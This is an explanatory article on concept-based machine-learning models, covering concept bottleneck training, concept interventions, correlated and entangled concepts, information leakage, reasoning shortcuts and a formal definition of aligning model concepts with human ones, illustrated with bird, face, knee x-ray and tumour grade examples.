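# Aligning concept-based models with human concepts that are entangled

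## What is a concept-based model, and what does it mean for concepts to be entangled?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts from internal values meant to represent properties a person can name and recognise, such as "striped", "beard" or "late stage". An ordinary neural network goes straight from raw input, such as the pixels of an x-ray, to an answer, and the numbers it computes on the way have no agreed meaning. A doctor using a concept-based model can see which properties it has detected, compare them with the image and overwrite the wrong ones. Researchers built such models to recognise faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) then showed how to turn almost any deep network into a concept-based one, and its design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), is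 now the standard.

The properties people name rarely vary independently. In photographs of celebrities, beards tend to appear with neckties, and tumours that look aggressive under the microscope are more likely to have spread. A model trained on such data can learn a quantity that is meant to represent beards but also partly responds to neckties. Researchers use "entanglement" for both the correlation in the data and this fault in the model, although the two need different remedies.

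### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept-based model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder, $g$, takes an input $x$ and outputs $k$ numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor, $f$, takes only those $k$ numbers and outputs the label, so the whole model computes $f(g(x))$. The middle layer is a bottleneck because the input can affect the label only through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues' main test case was grading knee x-rays for osteoarthritis, using 36,369 observations. The label is a severity grade with four levels. The ten concepts are features that radiologists score when they assign that grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the encoder, the researchers resized one layer of a standard image network to ten units and trained each unit to match one concept. The predictor was a small three-layer network. Training requires images that have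 both concept labels and a final label, but at test time the model needs only the image.

Training minimises two losses, that is, two measures of error. The concept loss compares the encoder's outputs with the true concepts $c$, and the label loss compares the final prediction with the true label $y$. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- Independent training fits the encoder on images and true concepts, and separately fits the predictor on true concepts and labels. The predictor meets the encoder's imperfect outputs only at test time.
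- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor on the encoder's outputs, so the predictor can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As it shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with an uninterpreted middle layer.

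The table gives the errors they measured on the x-rays and on a set of bird photographs described below. Knee errors are root mean square errors. Severity errors are on a scale from 0 to 3, and concept errors are in standard deviations.

| Model | Knee severity | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
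| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data, but it did on the bird data, where joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues attribute this recovery to joint training being free to adjust the concepts in whatever way helps predict the label. That freedom can also let a concept drift from its meaning.

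### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the encoder predicts a bone spur from a bright patch on an x-ray, but the radiologist can see that the patch is an imaging artefact. She can replace the bone-spur value with the correct one, which is called a concept intervention. The predictor then recomputes the severity from the corrected value and the nine other predicted concepts, without being retrained.

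Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying true values from the dataset, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on held-out x-rays. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That is a large gain from two corrections, but the simulated radiologist always gives the recorded value. The researchers say that a firm claim about doctors and models working together would need studies with people.

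How much a model benefits from corrections depends on how it was trained. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its predictor had learned from true values, but it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ did slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its predictor had learned from the encoder's own version of each concept, which differed from the true value. Interventions can therefore also test a model. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats intervenability, the degree to which correct interventions improve the final prediction, as a check on whether a model uses its concepts as the experts who labelled them would. He also points out that an intervention can be a hint instead of a correction. For example, a radiologist who already knows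 about a bone spur can tell the model before it processes the image.

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the model's predictions for the others. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, attributes this to the model's assumption that concepts are independent of one another given the image. Telling the model that a bird has a black crown therefore doesn't change its estimate of whether the bird has a black throat, although the two usually occur together.

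A concept intervention changes a number inside a model, whereas causal researchers use "intervention" to mean a change in the world, such as a change to a patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling. Swelling may predict arthritis very well, so giving the model the correct value for swelling may help it grade the knee, but making the knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### Looking for concepts in a finished network

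The alternative is to leave an ordinary network as it is and search it for concepts afterwards. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) call tools that do this concept-based explainers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. A closely related tool is the concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal space that researchers take to represent the concept.

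Probes require no retraining, so the network keeps its accuracy, but they recover concepts less well than bottleneck models do. In Koh and colleagues' comparison (last row of the table), the best linear probe had an average concept error of 0.68 on the knee data, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and got 9.3% of concepts wrong on the bird data, against roughly 3%. Even a perfect probe would show only that the network contains information about bone spurs. It wouldn't show how to adjust the network's activity so that only this information changes, which makes it hard to check whether bone spurs affected the answer. Marconato and colleagues add that the concepts an explainer extracts may not be faithful to the network, because they need not capture the same information as its internal state.

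### Birds and celebrities

Research in this field often uses two sets of photographs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes one of them, usually called CUB. CUB contains 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr. Online crowd workers marked each picture for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 options.

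The workers were not bird experts, and their labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crow pictures are labeled "black wings", every crow picture gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that hold for at least ten species, which left 112. Because of the vote, all training pictures of a species share one set of concept labels, so at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts occur, one per species. Males and females of a species get the same labels even where they look different. Some of the dependence between concepts in CUB therefore comes from the birds themselves, and some comes from the cleaning.

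Koh and colleagues also used CUB to show how a model can pick up an accidental correlation. They cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared on one type of background, and for the test they reshuffled the pairings. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as a wing colour appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less strongly correlated with any one of them. The researchers caution that a different set of concepts might not offer this protection.

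The standard dataset for faces is CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014). It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), and a professional labelling company marked each image for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Each image has its own labels, so concepts can combine more freely than in CUB, but they still tend to occur together. Liu and colleagues noted a high correlation between "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", which reflects the labellers' taste as much as anything about faces.

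### Correlated concepts that can still change separately

In Park's example of a common cause, three of the four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one of the four without earrings. Both items are typical of people who have dressed up, and neither causes the other. Among people who have dressed up, knowing whether someone wears earrings doesn't help predict whether they wear a necklace.

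Mutual information puts a number on how closely two such concepts go together. It is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols, $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$, with $H$ standing for uncertainty. Four of the eight people wear a necklace and four do not, which makes 1 bit. Once the earrings are known, the odds are three to one in one direction or the other, and a three-to-one split has an uncertainty of

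$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits.}$$

The earrings therefore give about 0.19 bits of information about the necklace. The measure is zero for independent variables. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which concept causes the other, or whether a third thing causes both.

If all eight people are given earrings, the same four still wear a necklace. The concepts are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. Marconato and colleagues define variables as disentangled if, with their common causes held fixed, setting some of them to new values does not change the distribution of the others. Their example is the colour and shape of an object. Even if a collection consists mostly of red balls and blue cubes, repainting a ball does not change its shape.

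The way people gather data can also create correlations. In CelebA, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), beards and neckties occur together almost only in images of men. A less visible case is in the knee data, where radiologists scored most of the concepts only for participants who reached a threshold severity in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zeros for everyone else. Bone spurs and hardened bone are therefore both marked absent for a large group of patients, partly because radiologists didn't score them. More data, or differently chosen data, can weaken these correlations.

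### Causes, meanings and mixtures

Concepts can also be entangled because one causally influences the other. Marconato and colleagues give the example of the temperature and colour of a piece of metal. Heating the metal enough makes it glow, but painting it doesn't change its temperature. A person who uses both words would not accept as "temperature" a quantity in the model that could rise a thousand degrees with no effect on the quantity named "colour". A method that made the two quantities independent would therefore take the model further from the human concepts.

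Concepts can also overlap in meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is that "black" entails "dark colour". A bird can be dark without being black, but every black bird is dark, so resampling the data cannot weaken the link. Concepts can also be mutually exclusive, since a wing that is red all over cannot be black all over. *ReCBM* (2026), a variant of the CBM, therefore keeps co-occurrence, implication and exclusion in three separate tables, and its training penalises any pair of concepts that scores highly as both co-occurring and mutually exclusive. Human labels often don't follow such clear rules, because how far two concepts overlap can depend on the labeller. Koh and colleagues mention bird species whose bellies some crowd workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown.

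All of these are relations between the concepts themselves, and concepts related in any of these ways are *dependent concepts*. A model can also mix concepts internally. In an *entangled representation*, one component carries more information about other concepts than their real relation explains. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate this with CelebA's attribute for bangs (a fringe over the forehead). If changing the hair in a photograph from black to blond, without changing the cut, alters the model's score for bangs, then the component for bangs also carries information about hair colour. Debole and colleagues distinguish this fault from the natural correlations that come with a biased sample.

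Either condition can occur without the other. A model may have one quantity that responds only to beards and another that responds only to neckties, but the two will still be correlated across CelebA because beards and neckties are. A model may also blend two concepts that are unrelated in the world if the blend helps it predict the label. We can therefore conclude very little from a correlation between two of a model's concepts until we know how strongly the true concepts correlate.

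### Tumour grade and tumour stage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of medical concepts, tumour grade and stage, for which the difference has consequences. The National Cancer Institute's *Tumor Grade* defines grade as how abnormal the cancer cells look under a microscope. Stage describes how large the tumour is and how far the cancer has spread. A pathologist can determine the grade from a tissue sample without knowing the stage, and the definitions share no terms.

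Tumour grade and stage are correlated. Thoresen (1982), in *Histological grading and clinical stage at presentation in breast carcinoma*, examined 297 breast cancers in Norway. The highest grade made up 17% of stage 1 tumours, 28% of stage 2, 38% of stage 3 and 68% of stage 4. Thoresen's explanation is close to a common cause: tumours that progress quickly have more abnormal cells and are also further along by the time a doctor finds them. If the four stages are weighted equally, these percentages imply that knowing the stage removes about 0.15 of the roughly 1.56 bits of uncertainty about grade, leaving about nine tenths of it. The series is old and small, so these figures are only a rough guide.

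A model's grade score should carry about as much information about stage as the true grade does. If it carries much more, the model has mixed the two concepts. Parisini and colleagues count this as a form of leakage and warn that such a model may be unsafe for clinical decisions. The patients at risk are those whose grade and stage don't match in the usual way, such as the 17% of Thoresen's stage 1 patients whose small, early tumours were of the highest grade. A grade score that partly reflects stage would tend to be too low for them, and a high-grade cancer may need more aggressive treatment right away, according to the National Cancer Institute.

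## Why can a model predict every concept correctly and still mix them up?

Concept-based models are usually judged by concept accuracy, the share of concept values they predict correctly. A model can have high concept accuracy and still confuse two concepts, for two reasons. If the concepts are correlated, the model can predict one from the other. If the model expresses each concept as a score with decimals, that score can hold more information than the yes-or-no value it represents.

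### A grade detector that responds only to stage

Suppose that half of all tumours are high-grade, half are late-stage, and the two properties agree in 90% of patients, a much closer link than in Thoresen's Norwegian series. A thousand labelled patients then divide like this:

| | Late stage | Early stage |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | 450 | 50 |
| Low grade | 50 | 450 |

A "grade" detector that responds only to stage is right about 900 of these patients, an accuracy of 90%. If grade and stage were independent, each cell would hold 250 patients and the detector's accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The fault is visible only in the 100 mismatched cases, because a true grade detector would give the same answers on the other 900.

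Even a detector with 98% accuracy can mix up grade and stage. It makes 20 errors per thousand patients, and if all 20 are among the mismatched cases, it gets one in five of those cases wrong. Its accuracy would then drop to 90% if grade and stage became independent.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a model has to predict whether a bird has a black throat, and already knows $s$ other facts that can serve as clues, such as a black crown. Each clue is present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and when present it gives the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. Then some predictor that ignores the throat altogether has an error of at most

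$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them is present. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and right 98% of the time, the bound is about 5%. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, so experiments are needed to test whether training finds it.

### How strong the correlation has to be

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained networks to predict which shapes were present in an image. They generated sets of 10,000 images, with two to four objects per image drawn from six shapes. In one series of sets, they raised the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces) from 0 to 1. They then tested every network on images in which the shapes appeared independently of one another.

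Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere, which is harder to learn, fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. If each shape appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two agree in 95% of them. The 90% agreement in the tumour example corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, at which these networks still learned both shapes. The threshold was lower with less training data, probably in part because there were fewer mismatched images to learn from.

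At a correlation of 1, the data contain no mismatched cases, and the outcome depended on the pair. With torus and icosphere, the network learned the torus (99.5%) and failed on the icosphere (43.1%). With cube and sphere, it partly learned both (66.1% and 78.4%). Accuracy also fell for some shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were correlated with neither. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the network never learned once it could detect cubes by looking for tori. In support of this, training a separate network for each shape raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 percentage points.

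An ordinary test set hides all of this because it has the same correlations as the training set. In one network trained at a correlation of 0.89, the usual test accuracy did not reveal the problem with the icosphere. Measuring accuracy on the mismatched images revealed it, as did deleting the icosphere from the picture and checking whether the prediction changed. Giving mismatched images more weight in training reduced the fault, raising accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This cannot help at a correlation of 1 because there are no mismatched images to reweight.

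Real photographs show a milder version of the same pattern. On the bird dataset CUB, Heidemann and colleagues found that accuracy on mismatched images fell as the correlation between two concepts rose. Only 119 of the 5,095 concept pairs they tested had a correlation above 0.6, so severe cases are rare in this dataset.

### Predicting the colour of a hidden tail

If a network predicts wing pattern from the wing, changing other parts of the picture should have little effect on the prediction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) checked this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. It used pictures for which its CBMs had predicted the concept correctly. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg, under both joint and independent training. The paper cautions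 that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Hiding parts of the picture is a more direct test. Raman and colleagues blacked out the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, it moved by 0.113 on average, and by almost as much (0.107) when they blacked out an unrelated part. In one picture, the model still gave the right tail colour with the tail hidden, and the researchers conclude that it inferred the colour from the head and body. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that models could make predictions about a bird part that wasn't visible.

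Inferring concepts from the species works unusually well on CUB, because a majority vote gives every image of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict all 112 labels, whether or not the parts are visible.

Models can also mix up concepts that aren't correlated. Raman and colleagues built images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. Seven-layer networks predicted every concept correctly, yet changing only pixels outside the relevant shape could move a concept's score by more than 0.9. This is weaker evidence of mixed concepts than the hidden tail, because the researchers searched for the most damaging change, and ordinary networks are known to be fragile under such searches. Their more practical finding is that training on a wider variety of concept combinations made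 scores more stable. When the training data included half of the available combinations, two images with the same true value differed in score by at most 0.06 on average in the synthetic data, and by 0.14 on CUB.

### Information in the decimals

Most CBMs give the label predictor a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Suppose a grade detector produces these:

| Patient | Grade score |
|---|---|
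| High grade, late stage | 0.95 |
| High grade, early stage | 0.75 |
| Low grade, late stage | 0.25 |
| Low grade, early stage | 0.05 |

Rounding each score gives the correct grade every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. But you can also tell the stage of every tumour from the four scores. A network that treated late stage as partial evidence of high grade would produce similar scores.

This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga gives the current definitions. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the label. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value does, so $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. Task leakage occurs when the representation carries more information about the label than the true value does, so $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. With 90% agreement,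 a tumour's true grade carries 0.53 bits about its stage. The scores in the table carry a full bit, so 0.47 bits have leaked. Real models have continuous scores, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. Most researchers regard leakage as a defect, although Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is useful.

Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. If a pathologist confirms that an early-stage tumour is high-grade, she replaces the model's score of 0.75 with 1. The label predictor has learned that scores near 1 belong to late-stage patients, so it may now treat this patient as late-stage.

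Margeloiu and colleagues tested how much information a single concept score can carry by training knee x-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted severity from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. A score meant to record one feature of the knee therefore carried most of the information the model needed to grade severity. Joint training encourages this because any information in the score that helps predict severity lowers the label loss.

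Sequential and independent training performed much more like the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. Sequential training may leak too, since its error in their table was no higher than the oracle's for any of the ten concepts and was as much as 0.09 lower.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed this with concepts that were irrelevant to the label. They removed every four and five from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. They then trained a second network to predict from the encoder's two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Predicting from the true concept values could give no better than 50% accuracy, but the second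 network reached 69% using the scores.

A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for that concept, such as the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits resemble a four more than others, so the scores preserve a rough ordering of the images. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

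Scores for meaningless concepts can also help predict the label. When Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of pixel values, the scores predicted the label better as the number of concepts grew. Accuracy approached the 99% that a similar network achieves from the pixels. High label accuracy in a CBM is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the label.

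Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder, so the extra information is present in both, but only sequential training lets the label predictor learn to use it.

### Remedies that failed

A natural idea is to give the extra information its own place in the model. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts and a label that was positive if at least two of the concepts were. They used the AUC to measure how well each unit in the bottleneck predicted each concept. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

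With all three concepts in the bottleneck and joint training, each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999, but also predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. The true concepts were independent, so this relation came entirely from the model. When the researchers removed the third concept from the bottleneck, the two remaining units predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. The model's AUC for the label was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two remaining concepts. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't help. Its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, and the two labelled units continued to leak information.

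Concept whitening removes the correlations between a network's internal dimensions and rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. In one experiment, the resulting model passed the purity checks of the method's designers, but a separate network could still predict any of three digit concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

One reason is that the checks summarised each dimension as a single number, whereas the rest of the network used a whole grid of values. The other is that removing correlation doesn't remove every kind of dependence. For example, if numbers are spread evenly around zero, a number and its square are uncorrelated, even though the number determines its square.

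Converting scores to yes-or-no values before the label predictor uses them reduces the extra information they carry but doesn't eliminate it, since even random yes-or-no concepts carried some information about the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between components, but only where people believe the concepts are independent. For grade and stage, minimising it would also remove the real correlation.

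### When the correlation changes after training

A hospital might train a model on patients from a screening programme and then use it on patients referred with symptoms. If grade and stage agree less often in the second group, the stage-based detector loses accuracy even though the model has not changed.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a test in which most training photographs of beds also contained cats, while the test photographs of beds contained dogs. To help the models, the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero at test time. For a CBM with a linear label predictor, accuracy on beds fell to zero, and they concluded that the model had relied entirely on the link between cats and beds. The drop is odd because a score that responded only to cats should already have been low for photographs with dogs, so setting it to zero should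 have changed little. Either the score responded to more than cats, or zero did not mean "absent" in that model.

Interventions also depend on the correlation. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting concepts helped more as the correlation between them increased, in models able to learn the relation. Such a model can also use a corrected stage to infer grade, but this helps only while the correlation holds. The inferred grade is right nine times in ten when stage and grade agree 90% of the time, but only five times in ten when they are uncorrelated. The same risk applies to autoregressive CBMs, which predict each concept partly from the previous ones.

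### Right labels from wrong concepts

Some models learn with few concept labels or none. Neurosymbolic models, for example, combine a network that predicts concepts with logical rules that turn the concepts into a label. The rules are meant to force the concepts to take their intended meanings, but they often don't. A model has learned a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies every rule and gets every training label right but uses the wrong concepts.

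Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use the task of deciding whether two handwritten digits have an odd or even sum. A model could classify every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0. Given a 7 and a 2, it would compute 1 + 0 instead of 7 + 2 and still correctly answer "odd". It would be right about every possible pair without distinguishing a 7 from a 3. The same fault could be dangerous in a self-driving car. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights and still predicts "stop" correctly, because both mean stopping. The error appears only when another task depends on the difference between them.

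A CBM usually has to learn the rule as well, which makes more shortcuts possible. Suppose the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could reduce each digit to 1 or 0 as before and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training pairs, but for a 2 followed by a 7 it gives −1, which isn't a valid label. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the model is given the rule and about 100,000 when it has to learn it.

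They also prove when shortcuts are impossible. Their theorem requires all of the following:

- The input determines the true concepts, so that a good enough encoder could recover them.
- The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
- No other fixed assignment of concepts, combined with any rule, gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data. Assignments that merely reorder or rename the concepts don't count.
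- The label predictor is never as confident about a blend of two concept values that imply different labels as it is about the more certain of the two.
- Training reaches the best possible fit to the labels.

Any model that meets these conditions has the intended concepts and the intended rule, up to reordering and renaming. The first two conditions are hard to meet in medicine, where an image may not determine a tumour's grade and the grade may not determine the outcome. The third is hard to check. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), which studies fixed rules, proves that shortcuts are impossible only if swapping any two concept values violates at least one rule. It also gives an example in which every such swap violates a rule, but a shortcut is still possible by exchanging more than two values in a cycle.

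The experiments fit the theory. If the label is the sum of the two digits and training covers all pairs, shortcuts are impossible. Only two zeros add up to 0, so the model can learn to recognise a zero, and the sum of a zero and any other digit is that digit. On this task, a CBM trained without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.99 on the concepts, where 1 is perfect. When the label was only whether the sum was odd or even, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the concepts.

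Concept labels help, but they don't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. When one kind of pair was missing from training, a CBM with concept labels for all its training data scored 0.97 on familiar pairs and 0.40 on the missing kind. Its score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true concepts.

### Would more accurate concept prediction solve the problem?

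Perfect accuracy would solve part of the problem. A detector that is right about all 1,000 tumours, including the 100 mismatched ones, cannot be responding to stage alone. Accuracy on mismatched cases is therefore much more informative than average accuracy. But no level of accuracy rules out leakage through the decimals, because accuracy depends only on the rounded scores.

For example, the units that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on all three concepts predicted their own concepts almost perfectly but still leaked information about the others. One way to detect this leakage is to replace the predicted scores with the true concept values. If the label predictor relies on the decimals in the predicted scores, its accuracy can drop.

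Park ran this test on several recent designs. Supplying all the true concepts improved three, including Park's own, but sharply reduced the accuracy of a label-free CBM, which learns without human concept labels. Scores in label-free CBMs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so a mismatch of scale may explain part of the drop.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both correct and deliberately wrong concept values. If the label depends on the concepts, correct values should improve the prediction and wrong values should worsen it. A model that gets its information another way should respond weakly to both, however accurate its concepts are.

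## What does it mean for a model's concepts to match a person's?

Accuracy tests can show that a model has confused two concepts, but they don't define the correct concept. Marconato and colleagues propose a definition based on communication. A model's concept matches a person's if the person can give it the name of their own concept and then correctly predict how it will behave. They call matching names in this way "name transfer", and a model is aligned with that person if its concepts allow it.

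### Two observers and a set of knobs

Suppose a person and a model both receive a photograph of a red ball. The paint, lighting and camera angle helped produce the photograph, and Marconato and colleagues call such causes generative factors. The model turns the photograph into internal variables, $M$, while the person turns it into concepts, $H$, such as colour and shape, which already have names.

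A person's concepts need not be the factors that produced the image. A colour-blind person may not distinguish two wavelengths of light that both affect a photograph. The ripeness of an apple depends on biological processes that most people can't describe, yet almost everyone recognises redness. A model could therefore recover the true causes of an image perfectly and still use concepts that its user doesn't understand. Concepts also vary with expertise, so alignment is always with a particular person or group. A doctor, for example, may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which most patients don't know.

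To explain name transfer, Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the model's variables. The person turns the colour knob and leaves the shape knob alone. If one variable changes predictably, the person can name it "colour". If that variable also changes when the person turns the shape knob, no single name fits it.

A researcher can change a ball's colour by repainting it and then take another photograph. Because researchers can't change a tumour's grade this way, they can only compare patients whose tumours differ in grade but not in stage, and those patients may differ in other ways too.

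Alignment also reduces the number of labelled examples needed to match the model's concepts to a person's. Suppose a person has ten yes-or-no concepts, and the model stores the same information in a scrambled form. Matching them can take up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, labelled examples. If the model is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each concept once is enough to find its match.

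### The definition for concepts that can change separately

The simplest case is a set of concepts that a person can change one at a time, such as colour and shape. They may still be correlated in the data. The model is aligned if each of its named variables can be written as

$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j).$$

Here $H_{\pi(j)}$ is the human concept matched to the variable $M_j$, $N_j$ is random noise unrelated to any concept, and $\mu_j$ is the rule that turns them into the variable's value. The rule must meet two conditions:

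- **No mixing.** As long as $H_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, changing the other concepts has no effect on $M_j$.
- **Consistent direction.** Raising $H_{\pi(j)}$ always raises the average value of $M_j$, or always lowers it. In symbols, either $\mathbb{E}[\mu_j(h', N_j)] > \mathbb{E}[\mu_j(h, N_j)]$ for every pair of values $h' > h$, or the opposite inequality holds for every pair.

Several variables may match the same concept. For example, a model can store a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

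The grade detector from the previous section does not meet this definition, despite its perfect accuracy. Its direction is consistent, since a higher grade always raises the score. But changing a high-grade tumour from late to early stage lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.75, so the detector mixes grade with stage.

An aligned grade score could still correlate with stage across a hospital's patients, because grade itself correlates with stage. The no-mixing condition concerns whether the score changes when stage changes but grade does not, so it distinguishes a fault in the model from a real correlation between grade and stage.

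The definition does not limit the noise, so an aligned concept can also be inaccurate. For example, a score could average 0.6 for high-grade tumours and 0.4 for low-grade ones, with large random errors that have nothing to do with stage. This score would meet both conditions but often give the wrong grade, so alignment and accuracy need separate tests.

### Why disentanglement is not enough

A disentangled representation is one in which each variable responds to at most one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the no-mixing condition, provided that the noise terms are independent. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee a consistent direction, however. These two invented scores both depend only on tumour stage:

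| Tumour stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Scrambled score | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Both scores are disentangled, and a computer could recover the stage from either. But a doctor who saw the scrambled score rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would probably conclude that the cancer was more advanced, even though the stage had fallen from 4 to 1. A score that was 0.5 for every patient would also count as disentangled, because no other concept affects it.

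Requiring a consistent direction rules out the scrambled score and the constant one. The requirement is cautious, because some people could learn to read a score that rises and then falls. It matters most for concepts with several levels, such as stage or size. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so any variable whose average differs between them has a consistent direction. For the yes-or-no attributes in CUB and CelebA, nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the no-mixing condition.

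### Concepts that belong together

The no-mixing condition can be too strict. Suppose a person describes an object's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and a model stores its distance and angle from the origin. An object at (3, 4) has a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it left to (0, 4) changes the distance to 4 and the angle to 90 degrees. Both of the model's variables depend on both of the person's, so neither matches a single coordinate. But together they specify the position exactly, and anyone who knows some geometry can translate between the two systems.

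Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by grouping concepts into blocks. In block-wise alignment, each block of the model's variables depends on only one block of human concepts, but may mix the concepts within it. In place of a consistent direction, the translation within a block must be invertible, so that, apart from noise, the person's concepts can be recovered from the model's variables. It must also be simulatable, which means a person can work out how a change in their own concepts will change the model's variables.

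People can't always simulate an invertible translation. Most people can follow a map that has been rotated, shifted and enlarged. A conformal transformation preserves angles but can bend a grid of straight lines into curves, and many people couldn't predict where a point would end up, even though the transformation loses no information. Marconato and colleagues also warn against putting unrelated concepts into one block. If a model mixed nose shape with sky colour, a user would struggle to understand why a different sky changed the variables for the nose.

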